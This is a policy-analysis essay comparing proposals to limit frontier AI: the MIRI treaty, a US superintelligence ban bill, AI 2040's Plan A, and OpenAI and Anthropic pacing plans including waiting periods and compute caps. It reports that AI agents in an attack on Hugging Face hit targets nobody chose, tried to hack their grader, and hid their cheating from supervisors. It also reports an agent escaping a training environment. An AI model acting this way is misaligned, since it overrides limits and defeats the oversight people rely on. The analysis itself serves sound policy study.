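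Sacks has made the same charge against Anthropic throughout the recent debate. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes their dispute in August. The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office where Americans wait for driving licences. Sacks predicted that a federal agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He also thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open models (models whose weights anyone can download). He sees concentration itself as a danger too. He says that he and his allies believe frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei believes it is too powerful to distribute.

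Sacks was objecting to pre-market testing, but much of this applies to a moving limit too, because someone has to judge whether a developer has met the conditions for the next step. The length of the queue depends on which models need approval. On 30 November Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more, so he argued that the rule would burden small developers while rich labs absorbed the cost. He has a point about the number, since *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that training a model with 10^26 operations will cost only $31 million by 2029. If cost is proportional to compute, training one with 10^25 would cost about $3 million, which plenty of start-ups could afford.

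The capture premise holds only if the rule applies to small firms and compliance costs them proportionately more. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow the frontier companies and spare smaller ones, by exempting developers with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants quite heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Incumbents would also be hard to blame for the Sanders and Casar bill if it would outlaw their own models. The charge of capture fits the limits that the labs propose much better than it fits a ban.

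The labs' proposals became more ambitious in the autumn. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's plan would let the government block training or releases. It would also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

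Sacks had already answered more bluntly in September that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, a point Bolt (2026) reports with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. This is a fair challenge. If Amodei thinks a 90-day wait is necessary, Anthropic could start waiting now. The usual defence is that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, whereas a law makes them all wait. But this is true only if the law covers all the competitors that matter.

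### Rivals abroad

Sacks says constraints would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kelly expects that a Chinese lead in AI would bring trillions in economic gains and an advantage in surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. This argument holds only if China can reach the capped level without American help and refuses any similar limit.

Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI content are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Labelling rules don't slow anyone down much, so the first example shows only that China is willing to regulate AI.

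This premise is in some tension with the first one. Someone who fears what China could do with very capable AI already believes it is dangerous in the wrong hands, so they can't easily dismiss other people's fears as panic.

### Rules that go stale

A law with a number in it can go out of date in more than one way. S.B. 1047 covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024, that many operations cost about $100 million, but computing was getting cheaper. Before long a developer could have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

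As chips improve, a cap on training compute alone that lawmakers meant for a few giant labs could come to restrict ordinary developers, much as rules written for traction engines came to restrict light cars. Better training methods could also let developers train dangerous models without exceeding the cap.

This argument depends on legislators being slow to notice such changes or act on them. Supporters of caps can reply that the law could include an expiry date, or that the limit could be raised as evidence of safety comes in. But an expiry date may not be enough. Parliament had to renew the 1865 Act every year, and the flag requirement still lasted thirteen years.

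### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

Some critics of caps take AI's progress seriously and don't expect the market to solve the problems it causes. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation based on this position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes a related case and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

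Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, then ask how to make drug testing faster.

They place themselves between two camps. One believes that superintelligence will overcome all such bottlenecks. They include many AI chief executives in this camp, and also some of the industry's fiercest critics, because those critics treat slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. The other camp treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Its members resist self-driving cars, for instance, even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

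Their position on caps is milder than Sacks's. They accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their priority is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on restricting access to them. If they are right, a cap could buy time but could not be the main protection.

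They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. By contrast, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. That estimate covers well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true.

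The bottleneck view also offers some support for caps. If hospitals need years to absorb the AI they already have, a 90-day wait before the next model delays few of the benefits. Criminals don't face the same bottlenecks, since a hacker can use a new model without waiting for a clinical trial. This is an argument for resilience, but also for keeping some models from being built.

### What opponents would do instead

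Opponents mostly want to start with existing law. Chisholm points out that the laws on fraud, negligence, civil rights, antitrust and securities already apply when AI is involved. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent after its chatbot invented a refund policy, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm likes this approach because it lets judges learn from real disputes and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent harm. The approach works well for refunds but less well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, since no court could make the company pay in full.

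Others would add rules on particular uses. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that "regulating the technology itself is like regulating the wind", and that governments should protect people from the technology's effects. Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the outcome as an investor in AI start-ups, has sent Congress a list of ideas, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. The firm would bar children under 13 from using AI without a parent's permission, ensure criminal law covers crimes committed with AI, and leave states free to enforce their own laws against harmful uses. It also wants two defensive measures: a federal office to study what AI can do in security, and changes to financial rules so that banks can use new technology to protect themselves.

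In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accepts some legislation. He writes that members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" rules, but that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He therefore sees an opening for modest rules that address the core concerns. Sacks leaves more to the companies and says making AI safe is up to its developers.

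Some opponents also say what would justify a new rule. Andreessen Horowitz's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* would regulate only "marginal risk", a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. Its example is the internet worm, which forced governments to rethink security. Chisholm would ask lawmakers who want to act before anyone is hurt to name the exact danger, explain why existing law can't deal with it, and keep the new rule narrow. Neither test rules out a cap. A supporter could name AI that automates AI research as the danger, but would then have to show that a cap can contain it and that liability and rules on use can't.

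## The case for a fixed ceiling on AI

Supporters of a fixed ceiling can meet Chisholm's demand that they name the exact danger. They fear that someone will build an AI so much more capable than people that nobody can ever take back control from it, and that it may kill everyone. Liability can't deal with that, because no court would be left to award damages. Rules on how people use AI can't either, if the AI pursues goals that nobody chose. Supporters would therefore forbid AI above a set level of capability until people know how to make it safe.

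The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty that could hold AI below a ceiling for decades. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence permanently, and a third plan would postpone it to 2040 through negotiation.

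### Why the limit has to come first

The argument begins with the weights that training produces, because nobody can read a model's goals from them or edit them to give it different goals. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users still find ways to get answers that a developer tried to block, and models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. If developers can't prevent that, they probably won't learn to control an AI that beats people at every kind of thinking before somebody builds one.

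Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, but they might not be able to do that with an AI that could permanently disempower humanity. Such an AI might kill people to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

Nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, so a government that waits for a clear warning may wait too long. A ceiling that is too low would delay AI's benefits by some years, and some people would die of diseases that better AI could have cured. That is a serious loss, but humanity would survive it. A ceiling that is too high is the greater danger because humanity might not survive the result.

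Acting early also makes a ceiling easier to enforce. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training, which takes thousands of expensive chips. Afterwards they would also have to control who runs the model, which is far more intrusive. A model that could automate much of AI research would make enforcement even harder, because it might find ways to train powerful successors on much less hardware.

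Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. But the case for a ceiling doesn't depend on the exact number, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller.

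The case for a fixed ceiling requires the risk to be more than a guess. Otherwise the same reasoning would justify banning any technology for which someone could imagine a fatal outcome. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is usually the wrong response to a dangerous technology, and their case depends on superintelligence being an exception. Anyone who doubts that AI could take and keep control from people will find the rest of their plan far out of proportion.

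### The MIRI agreement

The agreement would have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition, be the first members of its executive council, and use offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or sanctions, to bring in other countries.

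The agreement would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need the coalition's approval and supervision. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and about a thousandth of the training compute of today's leading models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used four or five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, so the agreement would freeze AI near its present level.

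A limit on compute wouldn't hold for long by itself, because research keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. On past trends, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

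The coalition would therefore also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that supervised training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative.

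Governments would first have to find existing AI chips. They could use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. The coalition would then require anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

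If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an unmonitored set of 16 would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone with such a set could quite easily cheat on the lower threshold but would struggle to cheat on the upper one, at least until training methods improved.

Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might handle much of the verification and permit a wider range of uses. The United States and China could each verify the other's compliance independently, since neither would trust the other or rely on an international inspector's findings.

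**Enforcement.** The coalition would first impose export controls on chips and chipmaking machines against countries outside the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and then to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force.

**Lifting the limits.** The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years reliably solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Developers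 couldn't raise the ceiling one step at a time by passing tests.

The plan has major drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list several. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair point about superintelligence, but the surveillance system would still be hard to dismantle if the danger turned out to be smaller than they think.

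Kapoor and colleagues would put resilience first. Supporters of a ceiling reply that attack is easier than defence in some fields, possibly including biological weapons, and that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. Some hope instead for a short pause in which AI itself does the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, since an early system may not be able to solve the problem, and a more capable one may not be trustworthy enough to be given it.

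The plan is weaker now than when it was drawn up in 2025. It was presented as technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, and it was meant to halt AI progress before AI could do much of the work of developing AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, suggests that this point is close or has already come. By the plan's own reasoning, once it comes, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

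### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. They want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", a phrase from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release Sanders's office issued three weeks earlier.

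*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it outthinks people in "most domains or tasks", or if it could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying either kind. In this respect it goes further than the MIRI agreement, which describes the conditions under which the agreement would end.

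A second ban covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, the first of the six listed characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the list also includes the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside their own company.

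Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026).

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, Stan reports. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Licensing and pre-market testing would thus replace the pause, while the two bans would stay in place.

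An American ban would not stop a Chinese lab. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to this. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, the objection is serious even for people who share the sponsors' fears.

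Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

The bill has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress, and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In November, Casar called for a smaller successor in the new Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought might attract some Republicans. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’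 AI* explains.

### Does the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen's charge that the bill would outlaw existing AI is hard to reconcile with its definition of superintelligence. Today's best models beat most people at many tasks, but "most domains or tasks" is a higher bar, and a great deal would depend on which tasks a court counted. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first used a much broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued before the bill. That definition included systems that merely "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have made a decent case against current models under that wording.

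The charge does hold against the ban on precursors. The sponsors themselves say today's models can already automate AI research, and they added in their press release that the models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the second. It also points to a third trait, because the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

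A defender of the bill could say that a press release isn't law, and that a court might take "automate" to mean doing the whole job without people. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to doing that. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and doubling the pace of progress is arguably a great acceleration. Even if a court disagreed, the hacking or the deception would be enough for the bill to apply.

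The sponsors may not mind. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes", and someone who believes today's models are already dangerous has good reason to ban them. But then the bill does much more than its title suggests. Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI may be true of simpler systems, but the word "possess" means a lab would have to get rid of a forbidden model. The MIRI agreement, which comes from people at least as worried as Sanders, would let the public keep using that model.

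Congress could fix this by applying the ban only to new systems or by raising the threshold for each trait. Casar's skinny bill would need more work. When an interviewer asked him how a ban on recursive self-improvement would operate, he pointed to the present bill, which, as Schlangen noted, never defines the term.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different way to achieve the same delay. The research group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. In a post announcing it, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation and "*not* a prediction".

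In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, companies in several countries meanwhile scale up AI slowly and together, within guardrails that governments enforce, and the governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Those limits still allow enormous change. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That figure comes from the project's economic model and deserves a good deal of doubt, but it shows how much more AI development Plan A would permit than the MIRI agreement would. Plan A's limit is fixed in the sense that it rules out superintelligence for a decade, while capability below that level keeps rising.

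The two plans also differ on research. MIRI would ban work on more capable AI, while Plan A would make all AI research public. Openness would let every government see what the others are doing and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no single company controls the first superintelligence. But it would also give useful ideas to anyone running a secret project, which MIRI wants to prevent. The AI Futures Project relies partly on deterrence to address this risk. It calls the approach "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, and the targets would be data centres.

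The project wrote a detailed story because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. This is a useful exercise, and in the scenario the deal works imperfectly and only just in time. But a coherent story can still be unlikely. One reader objected that Plan A seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and asked why a government that held that view would leave the technology in private hands rather than take over the companies.

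## The case for limits that rise as safety is shown

Many of the people who build AI share the fear behind a fixed ceiling, that AI could escape human control, but they think developers can learn to make it safe if progress slows enough. They would slow AI development, or hold AI at one level until developers show that the next is safe. They call this "pacing the frontier", a phrase that covers moving limits, waiting periods and caps on the computing power used for AI research.

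*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) contrasts pacing with a pause, which Leicht thinks could end with developers restarting from a worse position. Pacing means going faster when society is comfortable with its security and slower when it isn't. In mid-November Leicht complained that "no one knows what that means" in practice, but by the end of the month OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project had each published a more specific version of pacing.

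### From an open letter to a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

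The letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down later. That probably helps explain why staff at rival companies could agree on it.

In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the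 entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

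Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying the alignment of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can investigate those failures directly. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers used it well.

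This holds only if the lessons of today's models carry over to far more capable ones, which supporters of a fixed ceiling doubt.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for all the leading labs. In it, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it (Constantin, 2026).

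They propose two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it crosses each capability threshold. The suggested measure for the limits is perplexity.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If staff could follow a model's work well enough to notice when it cheats, but couldn't do this with a model twice as capable, labs would stop at the first model until they had better monitoring tools. This threshold is a sensible place to start because a lab that can't tell what a model is doing will struggle to show that any later step is safe.

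In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already described what a demonstration of safety might look like. It called for compulsory safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Unlike a check before release, this requirement would also cover experimental models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict.

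The November proposal leaves out what would make it enforceable. Constantin notes that it doesn't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for a lab that breaks the rules. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on their post.

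Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, but the missing number may be its smallest problem. A lab that judged its own safeguards could get past almost any numerical limit, because it would only have to convince itself that they were adequate. Even a vaguely worded limit could hold the lab back if an independent body had the power to refuse the next step.

OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful labs don't fall behind. It says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This shows that a lab can pause on its own, but also why it might hesitate to do so again. After Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" for the company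 on how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to support one.

### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, gives a more detailed plan with five elements for a law. Three of them (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators) would not limit capability by themselves. A fourth would slow frontier development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Like OpenAI's limit, this one would rise as safety improves, but a government would enforce it.

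The remaining element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a future model build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He wants the law to set a limit between these two cases. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

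*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a similar rule could work. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies those exact weights, to start a waiting period. During that period, the developer could test the checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but not use it for anything else. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems only show up when models work in groups or on long tasks. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already loose.

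The rule would allow training to continue during the waiting period because developers would otherwise submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate unused, so the next model could be a bigger and more dangerous jump in capability.

Anthropic is already trying a short waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the steps to cost the company much. These steps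 partly answer Sacks's remark that labs can slow down without Washington's permission, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law.

### What a fixed wait does to fast progress

The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a lab produces a new model every T days and uses each one to build the next. If a wait of W days adds fully to each cycle, the cycle grows from T to T + W days, an increase of W/T. The table shows the increase when T is six months (about 183 days) and when it is one month (30 days).

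| Waiting period | Six months between models | One month between models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 47% |
| 60 days | 33% | 200% |
| 90 days | 49% | 300% |

A fixed wait therefore slows development by a larger factor as progress speeds up. With a 90-day wait, the slower lab's cycle grows from six months to nine. The faster lab's grows from one month to four, so it builds three models a year instead of twelve. Even an AI that could build its successor instantly would be limited to about four generations a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

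Real waits would do less than this, because a lab can continue its research while it waits. It can use the last model that has completed its wait, which is usually only a little weaker. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Each day of waiting therefore led to between two and three days of total delay. If the lower ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

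Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will presumably spend those six weeks improving the methods for the run.

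The exact figures deserve little weight, because they all depend on one group's account of how AI research speeds up. In that account, AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything by July 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI takes longer to learn whether a better test score reflects a real improvement, which moves the date to February 2029. With progress that much slower, a fixed wait would take up a smaller part of each cycle, but it would have more time to take effect.

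### Capping the share of compute

The AI Futures Project would also limit the computing power that labs devote to making AI more capable. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a model is safe. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on risk itself as the ideal, with independent assessors and a rule such as "less than 1% existential risk per month". But assessors can't measure such risks that precisely. The monthly figure also makes the risk look small, since a steady 1 percent a month adds up to more than 11 percent a year. The paper suggests starting with simpler rules. One would require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else.

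The project's more recent plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), sets the limit directly. It begins with disclosure. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each as capability work or something else, and publish the totals once an independent auditor has checked them. In the paper's example, a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. About 2 percent goes to customer conversations that the lab also uses for training, which brings the capability share to 66 percent.

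The company would then move most of that compute to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on the capability share, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", or runaway progress through recursive self-improvement, by about a year. The estimate is based on the role of compute in AI research. Labs need it to train models, run experiments and run the AI agents that do a growing part of the work, so the cap would limit all three.

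A rough calculation shows why a delay of a year is plausible. Cutting capability research from 66 percent of the example lab's compute to 15 percent would leave that research with less than a quarter of its previous compute. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that total compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, capability research would take about 17 months to regain the amount it had before the cap. Researchers would also find better methods in the meantime, so the actual delay could well be shorter.

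Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable arrangement in place, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement. They admit that capability research is hard to separate from other work. Their definition includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, so the cap would restrict some safety research too. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined cheat could defeat a basic form of the audit, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

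A waiting period would need similar audits. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that a lab could break almost any pacing rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor who sees only some of a lab's chips can't tell whether the lab is already running its newest model on the others to do research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as equal to or slightly better than a waiting period, and a combination of the two as better than either alone. A cap slows research immediately, but a waiting period does more in the long run.

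The AI Futures Project would take compute from capability research and give much of it to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether a lab that wants more safety research should instead take the compute from its customers, which would leave the pace of AI unchanged. In his model, doing so early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

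If Gan is right, safety research matters much more than the slowdown. But his model limits in advance how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show what a long delay would achieve. It also assumes that more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety, which the people who want to stop AI altogether doubt.

### Why not stop?

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if the company ever stopped believing that developers could do so safely.

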